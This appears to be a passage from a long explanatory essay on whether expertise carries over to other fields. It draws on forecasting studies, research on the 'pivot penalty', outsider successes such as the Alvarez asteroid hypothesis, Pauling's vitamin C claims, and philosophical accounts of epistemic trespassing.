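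Tetlock has also objected to how people use his results. CNN Money's reviewer said that experts "don't actually exist". During Britain's referendum campaign on European Union membership, the politician Michael Gove cited the book as a reason to doubt the experts who opposed leaving. Tetlock called this a "somewhat dangerous misreading". The undergraduates' scores support his objection. They forecast less accurately than the experts, so people who ignore experts may end up with worse forecasts unless they use a statistical model instead.

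### Bombs, borders and a pandemic

Tetlock later published evidence that specialists can outperform other experts on forecasts after all. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) assessed forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasts covered which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and where national borders would move, both of which change slowly and rarely. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

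*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports each group's accuracy as an area under the curve (AUC). Here, the AUC is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that acquired nuclear weapons than to a randomly chosen country that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasting scores 1. On the 25-year nuclear questions, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, so specialists put about 3 pairs in 100 in the wrong order and generalists about 11. The specialists' lead was larger for distant years than for near ones.

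Both scores are very high, and *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* suggests that the questions were fairly easy and the forecasters unusually good. For example, anyone could have predicted that Luxembourg would not build a nuclear weapon. Still, this is one area where knowing the subject helped. Perhaps this is because a weapons programme takes years and leaves evidence that a specialist can interpret, while a border can move because a government suddenly collapses. If so, the value of specialist knowledge depends on whether the causes of an event are already visible when the forecaster makes the prediction.

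In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople to predict four numbers describing the COVID-19 pandemic's impact by the end of that year, with a best estimate and a range for each (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). They counted people as experts if they worked in a relevant field, such as epidemiology or statistics.

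The experts were more accurate and better calibrated than the public, even when Recchia and colleagues compared them only with the quarter of laypeople who had scored highest on a numeracy test. General skill with numbers therefore does not explain the experts' lead. However, numerate laypeople are not equivalent to specialists from other quantitative fields, such as physicists, and the "experts" included statisticians, who may not have known much about viruses.

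The experts' predictions were still far off. According to CIDRAP's *Experts' COVID predictions imperfect but better than public's*, the official number of British COVID deaths by the end of 2020 was 75,346. The median expert had predicted 30,000, about 60% too low, and the median layperson 25,000, about 67% too low. Anyone using either estimate to decide how many hospital beds to prepare would have gone badly wrong. On average, the experts' ranges contained the true number for 1.8 of the 4 questions.

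Social scientists did worse than this when they forecast how society would change in the first year of the pandemic. According to the researchers' summary, reposted by The Living Library as *The limits of expert judgment*, the social scientists were generally no more accurate than samples of the public and often worse than simple statistical models, even though they were forecasting the kind of change their own disciplines study. Epidemiologists had established models of how infections spread, and social scientists may have had nothing as useful for predicting changes in a whole society.

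In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament with 169 people on long-term threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Some were specialists in one of these subjects. Others were "superforecasters", people who had proved unusually accurate in earlier competitions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025.

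On these questions, superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects, were about as accurate as experts in the subject. This result does not extend to a chemist with a doctorate but no such record. AI was a partial exception. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated it the most. Expecting little change usually makes forecasts more accurate, but not when a field is changing fast, and people working in that field may notice the change sooner.

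Some readers take such results as evidence for a general skill of judgement, largely independent of field. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2016), a blog discussion of a study in which experts predicted the results of experiments, proposes a separate "rationality" skill. High intelligence and scientific training partly predict it, but people can acquire it in any field or in none. The blogger admits that the results for business students don't fit this explanation. If the proposal is right, a doctorate is some evidence of good judgement about unfamiliar subjects, though weaker evidence than a few dozen scored forecasts.

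### Why forecasts and factual questions give different pictures

Specialists look much better when the question already has an answer. Gravitational-wave physicists easily outscored astronomers and astrophysicists in Harry Collins's test, and Schunn and Anderson's memory researchers were much better than other psychologists at working out which theory was wrong. Tetlock's main results show no similar gaps between specialists and people in neighbouring fields.

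One reason is that knowledge can improve a forecast only so much. The *Brier score*, which the intelligence agency used in its competition, illustrates this. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and what happens, counting 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an election is so close that, even with all the information available, the government has a 60% chance of winning. A specialist who knows this and says 60% can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The table compares this with other people's scores, and with scores on a yes-or-no factual question that specialists answer correctly 95% of the time. All the numbers are made up.

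| Question | Person | Probability given | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Well-calibrated specialist | 60% | 0.24 |
| Forecast | Outsider with no idea | 50% | 0.25 |
| Forecast | Overconfident specialist | 90% | 0.33 |
| Factual | Specialist, sure of the answer | 95% | 0.05 |
| Factual | Outsider with no idea | 50% | 0.25 |

The specialist's knowledge improves the score by 0.20 on the factual question but by only 0.01 on the forecast, where the overconfident specialist loses much more than that by saying 90%. The overconfident specialist in this example may know as much as the well-calibrated one, and more than the outsider, but still scores worst. Specialists could therefore have real knowledge of a region and score no better for it in a study like Tetlock's.

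How accurate a forecast can be depends on its subject and how far ahead it is made. Gardner and Tetlock compare political forecasting with meteorology, where forecasts are good for a few days but little better than chance after a week. They think political forecasts reach this point quickly, because people keep adjusting to what they expect others to do. An Egyptian deciding whether to join a protest in 2011 had to guess how many others would come, and so did everyone else, so no amount of reading about Egypt would have revealed the turnout. Nuclear weapons programmes seem to be more like the climate, which can be predicted further ahead than the weather. That would explain why specialists kept their lead over 25 years.

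The two kinds of test also give different results because they use different kinds of questions, so the size of a specialist's lead over other experts depends partly on who wrote the test. Tetlock's questions excluded whatever experts thought too obvious to ask, which made specialists look more like everyone else. Harry Collins's questions were about fine points of the subject, which probably had the opposite effect. Neither set is a random sample of the questions that people ask experts, and nobody has drawn one.

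A physicist interviewed about a new vaccine might be asked whether it causes a particular side effect and how many people will agree to have it next winter. Immunologists may already know the answer to the first question from trials, so the physicist could be much less accurate than they are. The second question calls for a forecast about human behaviour. The physicist might do about as well on it as an immunologist, and both might do worse than someone who just looked up last winter's figure.

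## How do researchers fare when they move into a new field?

A physicist who answers a journalist's question about vaccines may have read only a few papers on them. Researchers who publish in a new field prepare much more thoroughly. They spend months on one question, often with new collaborators, and have to satisfy reviewers who know the subject. If a credential is a sign of ability outside its own field, that ability should show in their work. Their papers also let other researchers compare the same people's work near their usual subject and far from it.

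Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, studied 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015 and about 1.7 million US patents. They found that the larger a change of research direction, or "pivot", the less impact the work tends to have.

### Measuring how far someone has moved

The measure assumes that the journals a paper cites show what knowledge it draws on. For each author, Hill and colleagues counted how often the author's papers from the previous three years cited each journal, and then did the same for the new paper. This gives two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, which they compared with a standard formula called cosine similarity:

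pivot size = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The dot product *a* · *b* is the sum, across all journals, of the two counts multiplied together. The length |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in *a*. A pivot of 0 means the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and a pivot of 1 means it cites none of them.

Suppose an author's earlier papers cited a physics journal 3 times, a materials journal 4 times and a medical journal 0 times, or (3, 4, 0), and a new paper cites the same journals (4, 3, 0) times. The products of the matching counts add up to 12 + 12 + 0 = 24. Each list has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96 and the pivot is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. If the new paper instead cites the journals (0, 3, 4) times, the similarity is 12/25 = 0.48 and the pivot is 0.52.

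Three papers on COVID-19 from 2020 illustrate these numbers. A researcher who already worked on related coronaviruses had a pivot of 0.18, and one who had studied vaccines and immune responses for HIV and influenza had a pivot of 0.51. A third researcher, who had mostly published on the mathematics of urban crime, had a pivot of 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the spread of COVID-19. Even that background was useful, because some models of crime, like models of infection, assume that one event makes others more likely.

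Papers in the author's own broad field have an average pivot of about 0.5, and papers in a new field average about 0.7. Many pivots are therefore changes of topic within a field, and only the larger ones resemble a specialist leaving their subject.

### Fewer successes further from home

Hill and colleagues called a paper a "hit" if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. The table compares the papers with the smallest and largest pivots. The hit rates come from *Thinking of switching research fields?*, a Physics World news article on the study.

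| Outcome | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being a hit | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Citations compared with the average for the field and year | About 30% above | About 55% below |
| Average rank by citations (100 is the most cited) | 58 | 36 |

Some of this difference could arise because weaker researchers change direction more often. When the team compared papers by the same researcher, the gap in hit rates shrank from 5.2 percentage points to about 3.9. Most of the gap remained, so the same person tends to do less influential work further from their usual subject.

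The penalty appeared in 93.5% of the 153 fields with enough papers to test. The ten exceptions together contained only 0.18% of all papers. The penalty affected young and experienced researchers alike. Hill and colleagues estimated that papers in a new broad field were about 40% less likely to be hits.

Researchers usually choose when to move, and their reasons could affect how well they do in the new field. Someone might try a new subject because their old project failed, or treat it as a sideline and give it less time.

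### Moves that researchers had not planned

Retractions push researchers away from a subject at a time they did not choose. Hill and colleagues followed researchers who had cited one of 13,455 retracted papers before its retraction but had not written it. They compared these people with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year.

After the retraction, researchers who had cited the paper more than once increased their average pivot by 0.037 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points. Among the larger group who had cited it at least once, the average pivot increased by 0.025 and the hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points.

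This makes it harder to attribute the penalty to people's reasons for moving, but the fall is suspiciously large. Based on the ordinary differences between one researcher's papers, an extra pivot of 0.037 should lower the hit rate by only about 0.2 points. Forced moves may lower the hit rate more than chosen ones. The retraction may also have hurt these researchers directly by removing a result they were building on.

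The COVID-19 pandemic instead drew researchers towards a new subject. The team compared 83,000 papers on COVID-19 with 2.63 million other papers from 2020. It was too early to count citations, so they rated each paper by how often its journal had published highly cited papers. COVID-19 papers did better than other papers on average, but among them, those by researchers who had moved further from their earlier work still did worse.

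The penalty appeared in about 60% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with about 90% for other papers from that year. This fits the idea, suggested by Schunn and Anderson's work, that outsiders are at less of a disadvantage on questions that are new to everyone.

Researchers also worked with more new co-authors than usual on COVID-19. Papers with new co-authors tended to have more impact, but the penalty persisted with or without them, which suggests that collaborating may not be enough to avoid it. However, the comparison was between papers with more and fewer new co-authors, and a new co-author isn't necessarily a specialist in the new subject.

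### Is the work worse, or do fewer people notice it?

In Undark's *The Many Perils of the ‘Pivot Penalty’*, the biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu objects that a good paper can get few citations because nobody in the field knows its author. When he worked on a study of how the pandemic affected the US prison population, a colleague told him they couldn't see what it had to do with his expertise. Ogbunu thinks the pivot penalty supports the "cynical idea" that scientists win recognition through networks and pedigree, but he accepts that some of it comes from the difficulty of learning a new field.

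If he is mostly right, the penalty reflects readers more than researchers' judgement. Hill and colleagues have three kinds of evidence on this.

The first compares papers by the same author in the same journal, which should reach similar readers. Going from a pivot of 0 to a pivot of 1 lowered the chance of a hit by 4.1 percentage points among all of an author's papers, and by 3.1 points, about a quarter less, among the author's papers in a single journal. So differences in audience may explain part of the penalty, but probably not most of it. The comparison doesn't fully control for audience, because a large general journal has many separate groups of readers. It may also hide some real differences in quality, since editors have already rejected the weakest papers.

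The second kind of evidence comes from 1.07 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online before a journal accepts them. Nearly all the preprints with the smallest pivots appeared in a journal within five years, compared with about two-thirds of those with the largest. Reviewers can be prejudiced against outsiders too, but they are at least supposed to read the paper, whereas a researcher who has never heard of the author may not. If we count the unpublished third as failures, the hit rate for the largest pivots falls by another third. (The supplement to the study says two-thirds, which seems to be a slip.)

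The third concerns patents. Hill and colleagues had estimates of the value of about 800,000 patents owned by publicly traded companies, based on how the company's share price moved on the day each patent was granted. Patents further from the inventor's earlier work were worth substantially less. Investors have money at stake and little reason to care about an inventor's academic connections. But companies often decide what their inventors work on, and a company entering an unfamiliar market may be less able to profit from a good invention.

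This evidence makes it unlikely that reception explains the whole penalty. It doesn't show that researchers who move are wrong more often, because a paper's importance or influence doesn't establish whether it is correct.

An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of Hill and colleagues' study, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), suggested that the rewards of moving might come later, and questioned the use of journals to measure how far researchers had moved. The penalty was similar when Hill and colleagues counted citations over two, five or ten years, and it remained when they used 154 fields instead of journals. The reviewer also thought that they had not explored the benefits of moving enough. This objection is harder to answer, because a researcher may bring in an idea that specialists later develop in more successful papers of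 their own.

Moving can also make sense for reasons other than citations. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) studied American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China and then had trouble getting funding. Those who stayed closer to their old topics lost more funding, although here too changing topic was associated with fewer citations.

### Changing subject before the doctorate

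Unlike established researchers, people applying for a doctorate have little reputation or network to lose by changing fields. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large American research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject from the programme. The researchers measured the distance between the two subjects by comparing the words used in the abstracts of each subject's papers.

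Applicants from other subjects had slightly lower undergraduate grades. The average move between subjects was fairly short, roughly the distance from physics to astronomy. After allowing for grades and other differences, an applicant who had moved that far was 0.8 percentage points less likely to get in. The overall admission rate was 15%, so this is a relative fall of 5.3%, about the same as the effect of a grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale.

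Admissions committees may simply have been wary of unusual applicants. The penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone in the new field, which is some evidence for this. But on the study's main measure of distance, that difference could be due to chance. Such a recommendation may also show that the applicant had already learned some of the subject.

The students who enrolled give a better idea of whether the move itself was difficult. At any given time, those who had moved an average distance were graduating at a rate 10.7% lower than those who had not moved. The move may not have caused all of this difference. Xiang and colleagues point out that a taste for novelty, for example, might lead people both to change subject and to leave before finishing. Admissions committees had also rejected many applicants, so the full disadvantage of moving could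 be larger than these figures suggest.

Once enrolled, students from other subjects published about as much as the rest, and their papers received about as many citations. They were equally likely to be among the most productive or most cited fifth of their year. People who change subject early can apparently catch up, at least if the two fields are close and they receive several years of training in the new one. A professor who comments on another subject has usually had no such training.

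### Where outsiders do well

The best-known evidence in favour of outsiders comes from InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solving scientific problems. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2009), Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 problems from the laboratories of 26 companies. In most cases, the company's own scientists had already tried and failed. The website sent the problems to as many as 80,000 people, and 993 of them submitted solutions. The companies awarded prizes to 59 people for solving 49 of the problems.

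Jeppesen and Lakhani asked the entrants how far each problem was from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). Among the 320 who gave complete answers, those who rated the problem further from their expertise were more likely to win. In one case, a company's toxicologists could not explain some damage they had observed, and a specialist in the structure of proteins solved the problem using methods common in her field.

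The effect was small, however. Each step on the scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, and the statistical evidence for this was fairly weak. Most entrants also weren't working very far from their own field. Their average distance was 2.9, where 4 meant the boundary of their expertise. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that people whose expertise is much too far from the problem do badly, and that such people rarely entered.

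The entrants had also chosen problems they thought they could solve. Nearly three-quarters of the winners based their solution at least partly on one that they or somebody else had already developed. These winners noticed on their own that an old solution fitted a new problem, which most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to do. But thousands of people on the website were looking for a match, and only one of them had to find it.

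The choice of problems also favoured outsiders. Companies had no reason to offer prizes for problems their own specialists could easily solve, so the contests left those out. Tetlock's forecasting questions also left out what specialists find easy.

Outsiders also did well in a study of what happens to a subject after a leading scientist dies. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. It compared 3,076 small subfields in which they had worked with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

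After a star scientist died, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield, and other people published more. Azoulay and colleagues put that increase at 8.6% on average in the working-paper version of their study. Much of the new work came from people in other fields, and an unusually large share of it became highly cited. The newcomers had apparently been reluctant to challenge a star, which supports Ogbunu's view that social barriers hold outsiders back.

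The newcomers' papers even tended to get more citations than their own earlier work, according to Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019). This doesn't necessarily contradict the pivot penalty, because the newcomers had probably not moved far. The subfields, such as how budding yeast forms spores, were so narrow that an "outsider" could be a biologist who studied another process in cells. The newcomers had also chosen to enter just when a place had opened up. Azoulay told Undark that their work was probably not revolutionary.

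### How a physicist helped to explain the end of the dinosaurs

Some outsiders have come from much more distant fields. In 1980, four researchers at Berkeley proposed in the journal *Science* that an asteroid had caused the mass extinction that killed off the dinosaurs. Luis Alvarez had won a Nobel Prize for work in particle physics, and Frank Asaro and Helen Michel were nuclear chemists. The fourth, Luis's son Walter, was a geologist.

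Walter had been studying limestone near Gubbio, Italy, where a clay layer about a centimetre thick marks the time of the extinction. Many kinds of microscopic sea creature are fossilised in the rock below the clay, but nearly all are missing above it. He wanted to know how long the clay had taken to form.

Luis suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites. Meteorite dust falls at a fairly steady rate, so a layer that took longer to form should contain more iridium. The amounts would be tiny, but Asaro and Michel could detect them by bombarding samples with neutrons, which made some atoms radioactive, and identifying the elements from the gamma rays those atoms gave off.

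The clay contained about 30 times as much iridium as the surrounding rock, far more than a steady fall of dust could explain. Rocks of the same age in Denmark and New Zealand were also unusually rich in iridium, so the cause was not local. The team considered a nearby exploding star, but they did not find the form of plutonium it should also have left. An asteroid about 10 kilometres across would account for the iridium. Its impact would also have thrown up enough dust to darken the sky and stop plants from growing, which could explain the extinction.

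The physicist and the chemists contributed a way of measuring time, a very sensitive technique, and calculations about asteroids and stars, all of which work the same way whatever the rock contains. Walter contributed the question, the samples and the knowledge that this layer of clay marked the extinction. Without him, Luis would have had no reason to measure that clay. Walter in turn relied on other specialists, who had dated the rocks from their fossils and magnetism.

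Luis's Nobel Prize was therefore good evidence that he could design a measurement, but not that he knew what had killed the dinosaurs. Geologists and other specialists spent years testing the impact hypothesis, and in 1991 a team identified a huge buried crater of the right age in Mexico. Most specialists now accept that an impact was the main cause, although some think volcanic eruptions in India also played a large part.

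### Why famous outsiders are compatible with a low success rate

Successes like this one are easy to remember, and few people hear about the physicists whose theories of extinction failed. At the hit rates in Hill and colleagues' study, 10,000 papers with the smallest pivots would include 740 hits, and 10,000 with the largest would include 220. A historian could fill a book with those 220 hits and leave out the 9,780 papers that weren't hits.

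The evidence suggests that outsiders don't make up for more frequent failures with bigger successes, at least in citations. Hill and colleagues found that papers with small pivots were three to seven times as likely as those with large ones to be among the most cited, at thresholds from the top 10% to the top 0.1%. The PhD students who had changed subject were no more likely to be highly cited than those who had not.

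Outsiders can still be valuable as a group, because they try different things. Suppose 20 specialists all use their field's standard method on a problem, and it has a 30% chance of working. Since the method works for all of them or none, the chance that anyone solves the problem is still 30%. If 20 outsiders each try a different method, and each method has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

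In this made-up example, each outsider is one-sixth as likely to succeed as a specialist, but the outsiders as a group are about twice as likely to produce a solution. A company running a contest benefits from the group's better odds because it can test all 20 solutions and pay only for one that works. Someone listening to a single outsider on the radio has only a 5% chance of hearing a right answer, and usually has no way to test it.

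## When is it wrong for an expert to pass judgement outside the field?

People admire Luis Alvarez for venturing into geology. The chemist Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, also worked outside the field that had made him famous when he tried to show that vitamin C prolongs the lives of people with cancer. He has become the standard example of an expert who went too far. Much of what he claimed turned out to be false, but that doesn't settle whether he was wrong to claim it.

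Pauling did this work with Ewan Cameron, a Scottish surgeon who gave cancer patients about 10 grams of vitamin C a day, over a hundred times the recommended amount. In 1976 they compared 100 of Cameron's terminally ill patients with 1,000 similar patients from hospital records who had not taken the vitamin. Cameron's patients lived about four times as long on average, counting from the day doctors judged them beyond treatment.

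Nobody had assigned the patients to the two groups at random, and the date from which survival was counted was a matter of judgement. Suppose a patient will die on day 200 whatever anyone does. If the doctor gives up on other treatments on day 150, the patient survives for 50 days from that date. If the doctor gives up on day 50, the figure is 150 days. A surgeon who can offer vitamin C might give up on other treatments sooner, and in this example his patients would appear to live three times as long even if the vitamin did nothing.

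Doctors at the Mayo Clinic ran a randomised, double-blind trial comparing vitamin C with a placebo. In 1979 they reported no benefit among 123 patients. Pauling objected that most of these patients had already had chemotherapy, which he thought had weakened the immune system and kept the vitamin from working. The clinic ran a second trial, with 100 patients who had advanced bowel cancer and no previous chemotherapy, and in 1985 it again reported no benefit. Pauling then complained that the doctors had stopped the vitamin when a patient's cancer got worse, whereas Cameron's patients had kept taking it. As Ballantyne recounts, Pauling also accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

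The best argument on Pauling's side is that Cameron usually began with infusions of vitamin C into a vein, while the Mayo patients only swallowed capsules. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health later found that swallowing more vitamin C soon stops raising its level in the blood, because the gut absorbs less of it and the kidneys remove more. Infusions can raise the level many times higher. Trials of infusions have had mixed results. In a Chinese trial of 442 people with advanced bowel cancer, published in 2022, adding infusions to chemotherapy did not delay the growth of the cancer overall. In a University of Iowa trial of 34 people with advanced pancreatic cancer, reported in 2024, those who had infusions as well as chemotherapy typically lived for 16 months, compared with about 8 for those who had chemotherapy alone. That is a large difference, but the trial was very small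 and the patients knew which treatment they were getting.

Even if a larger trial confirms the Iowa result, that won't mean Pauling was right in 1976. He claimed much more than a benefit alongside chemotherapy in one kind of cancer, and the comparison he relied on could not support that claim. But his complaints about the Mayo trials had some basis, since those trials did not test the treatment exactly as Cameron gave it.

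The case shows that someone can win two Nobel Prizes and still judge medical evidence badly. We can't tell from it how often this happens, because people who write about overreach picked the example for its bad ending. Cameron, a surgeon who had treated cancer patients for years, made the same mistake, so it was not one that only an outsider would make.

### Ballantyne's argument

Ballantyne thinks that Pauling and other trespassers go wrong by holding confident views that they are not in a position to hold. His argument is about what experts should think once they realise that a question lies partly outside their field.

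1. An expert in a field has enough evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence.
2. Some questions need evidence or skills from two or more fields.
3. An expert in only one of those fields lacks the other field's evidence, its skills, or both.
4. Answering a question without the evidence or skills it needs is not a reliable or responsible way to form a belief.
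5. So experts who realise that they are in this position have a reason to become less confident in their answer, unless they have good reason to think that the gap does no harm.

The first premise allows experts to disagree and to be wrong. Many of Isaac Newton's views were mistaken, but he was an expert on the physics of his day because he had enough of the evidence then available and knew how to interpret it.

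Ballantyne calls the questions in the second premise *hybridized questions*. One of his examples is the question Alvarez worked on, what caused the dinosaurs' extinction. Answering it draws on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography.

A question can also become hybridized while experts keep working on it as before. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers mostly studied free will by analysing concepts and inventing thought experiments. Then neuroscientists and psychologists said they had found unconscious precursors of choices that seem free, and other researchers began to test how people respond to the philosophers' thought experiments. A philosopher who still said that people have free will was now answering a question that partly belonged to other fields. Ballantyne therefore thinks trespassing is common among ordinary researchers as well as celebrities. He also suspects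 that deans and grant agencies encourage it by funding interdisciplinary work.

Experts judging outside their field may lack the evidence, the skills to assess it, or both, and these problems need different remedies. A statistician may be able to judge the design of a cancer trial without knowing how long patients with that cancer usually live, but can look that up. A chemist may have read every study of vitamin C but be unable to see how the choice of patients might distort the results, and more reading may not help. An expert who lacks both the evidence and the skills is no better placed to judge than a layperson.

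People who find out that they are not experts on clinical trials have a reason to be less confident in their beliefs about vitamin C, even though the discovery is not evidence about vitamin C itself. Philosophers call this *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how well a person has formed a belief. Similarly, people who do a long sum after a night without sleep have a reason to doubt the answer, although their tiredness has nothing to do with the numbers.

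Ballantyne considers a good objection to this. A mechanic knows two fairly reliable tests for an engine fault, one that takes five minutes and one that takes several hours. If the quick test finds no fault, the mechanic can reasonably skip the slow one. Perhaps a chemist can likewise trust chemistry and ignore medicine. Ballantyne replies that the mechanic knows the quick test is reliable on its own, whereas someone who recognises that a question is hybridized has reason to doubt that one field is enough to answer it.

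The reply is correct, but the dispute then becomes whether a particular question is hybridized. A physicist doesn't need to learn engineering to reject the claim that a machine produces energy from nothing. Pauling might similarly have said that the effect of vitamin C on the body was a matter of chemistry. A critic would then have to show what chemistry leaves out, such as how doctors decide that a patient is beyond treatment.

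Ballantyne doesn't say how far confidence should fall. If Pauling had gone from 95% to 85% sure that vitamin C prolonged life, he would have followed Ballantyne's advice and probably still written the same books.

### Why the usual excuses rarely work

An expert who realises that a question is hybridized can learn the other field or answer a narrower question, and Ballantyne approves of both. The philosopher Al Mele learned enough of the science of free will to judge how it bore on the debate, though Ballantyne thinks few philosophers or scientists have done the same. Experts can also make a claim conditional, saying, for example, what would follow if the neuroscientists were right. Pauling could have said that vitamin C seems to prolong life if the two groups of patients were really alike. That would have been true and harmless, though newspapers would have been less likely to report it.

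Experts who want to keep a confident answer to the whole question need a defence. Ballantyne discusses three.

**The other field has nothing relevant to offer.** Ballantyne says this about astrology. Astrologers know things he doesn't, but he does not think their methods can establish their claims. He warns that it is easy to call a field worthless and much harder to be right about it. He has lost count of the philosophers who have told him that a famous puzzle in his own specialism, the theory of knowledge, is a complete waste of time. Outsiders who study a field closely enough to dismiss it responsibly are no longer trespassing. An outsider might instead know that the field's evidence could only strengthen their view, but on disputed questions the evidence usually supports more than one view.

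A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *on epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty* objects that this defence convinces only people who already think the field is worthless. Someone could dismiss religion or critical theory in the same way. The objection is weaker in the case of astrology, because anybody can compare astrologers' predictions with what happens, but it is serious for fields where outsiders can't test claims this way.

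Ballantyne asks outside experts who think their own evidence is conclusive why the specialists are still arguing. An expert who believes they have settled a question needs to explain why nobody else has noticed. Pauling's explanation was that the medical establishment was careless and dishonest. That explanation is easy to give, but an outsider needs good evidence for it too.

Ballantyne expects "my skills transfer" to be among the most common defences experts give for judging outside their field. The biologist Richard Dawkins, for example, has suggested that philosophers of religion have no expertise that scientists like him lack. Ballantyne replies that experiments give little reason to expect skills to transfer, and that newcomers to a field have no track record there. If a classical pianist claimed to play jazz like Oscar Peterson without having studied it, we would ask to hear them play.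 An expert whose skills do transfer still needs the other field's evidence.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers admit. They still don't think this justifies trespassing, because outsiders almost always lack a practical sense of when to defer and to whom. Deferring here means taking other people's opinions and the shape of a debate very seriously, and dissenting with care. People acquire this sense through long experience in a field. Harry Collins found something similar among the gravitational-wave physicists, who all knew which paper to ignore. In Pauling's case, a specialist in cancer trials would have been wary of any treatment that looked good only when compared with old hospital records.

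Ballantyne uses the disputed Dunning–Kruger effect to predict that most trespassers will be unmoved by his argument. The argument itself doesn't depend on the effect, because people can have a reason to be less confident even if they don't notice it.

### Investigating without concluding

Ballantyne distinguishes holding a confident opinion about another field's question from investigating it, and he thinks people may investigate questions far beyond their competence. Pauling would have done nothing wrong if he had proposed that vitamin C might help, pressed for a good trial and waited for the result. Much of what people admire in outsiders is this kind of investigation. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger began a 1944 book on biology by apologising for writing about a subject he had not mastered. The book drew several physicists into the study of genes, although some of its ideas proved wrong.

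Ballantyne suspects that most important questions are hybridized, so that "we must trespass to answer" them. He recommends collaboration. If a colleague from the other field tests an answer and finds it sound, the outsider has better grounds for believing it. He compares this to an easement, a legal right to cross someone else's land.

Pauling, however, had such a colleague. Cameron was a surgeon with long experience of cancer patients, and he thought the answer was sound. But he was committed to the treatment before he met Pauling, which made him a poor choice to test it. Ballantyne himself notes that an outsider may be unable to tell whether a collaborator represents the field or whether well-qualified experts disagree with the collaborator. It would be better to advise consulting a colleague who has no stake in the answer and is willing to say no. Even that might not be enough, since Hill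 and colleagues found that working with new co-authors did not remove the pivot penalty.

### Abuse of authority

Ballantyne's argument applies most directly to experts who realise that they are trespassing. Pauling apparently never did, and neither do many of the people who worry us most. DiPaolo (2021), in *What’s wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, takes this as a sign that the trouble lies elsewhere. DiPaolo sets four requirements for a good account of the wrong:

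- It should explain what is wrong in the cases that made people interested in trespassing to begin with.
- It should apply even to trespassers who don't admit that they are trespassing.
- The explanation should depend on the fact that the trespasser is an expert.
- It should explain why some kinds of trespassing are worse than others.

DiPaolo concludes that trespassing is wrong because it abuses an expert's authority and neglects the vulnerability of novices, who can't check what the expert tells them.

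By Ballantyne's standard, a chemist who privately believes that vitamin C cures cancer and tells nobody is as badly placed as Pauling. On DiPaolo's account the two differ greatly, because Pauling used his reputation to persuade sick people who couldn't judge his evidence. According to Ballantyne, makers of vitamin C tablets also paid for his campaign and grew rich on the sales. DiPaolo's account also explains why a dentist who holds forth about politics at a family dinner is no cause for alarm, since the relatives aren't inclined to believe someone just for being a dentist.

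The career of Frederick Seitz fits this account. Seitz was a distinguished solid-state physicist and a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. After retiring, he advised a tobacco company on funding medical research, and in the 1990s he became a prominent critic of climate science, a field in which he had done no research. In 1998 he wrote a letter urging American scientists to sign a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, the international agreement to limit greenhouse gases. He signed the letter as a past president of the Academy. It came with an article formatted like a paper from the Academy's journal, which had not published it. The Academy's council publicly dissociated itself from the petition.

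Seitz may have believed every word of the letter, but that makes little difference to DiPaolo's charge. His presidency was evidence of his standing in physics and his colleagues' regard for him. Readers who took it as evidence about the climate made a mistake that the letter encouraged.

If the wrong is misleading people about one's authority, a disclaimer might fix it. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposes a guideline that experts speaking outside their field should say they are not speaking as experts when listeners are likely to take their words as expert testimony. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, argues that a disclaimer is not enough for a witness in court. It probably wouldn't have been enough for Pauling's readers either, since they already knew that he was a chemist and that many doctors disagreed with him.

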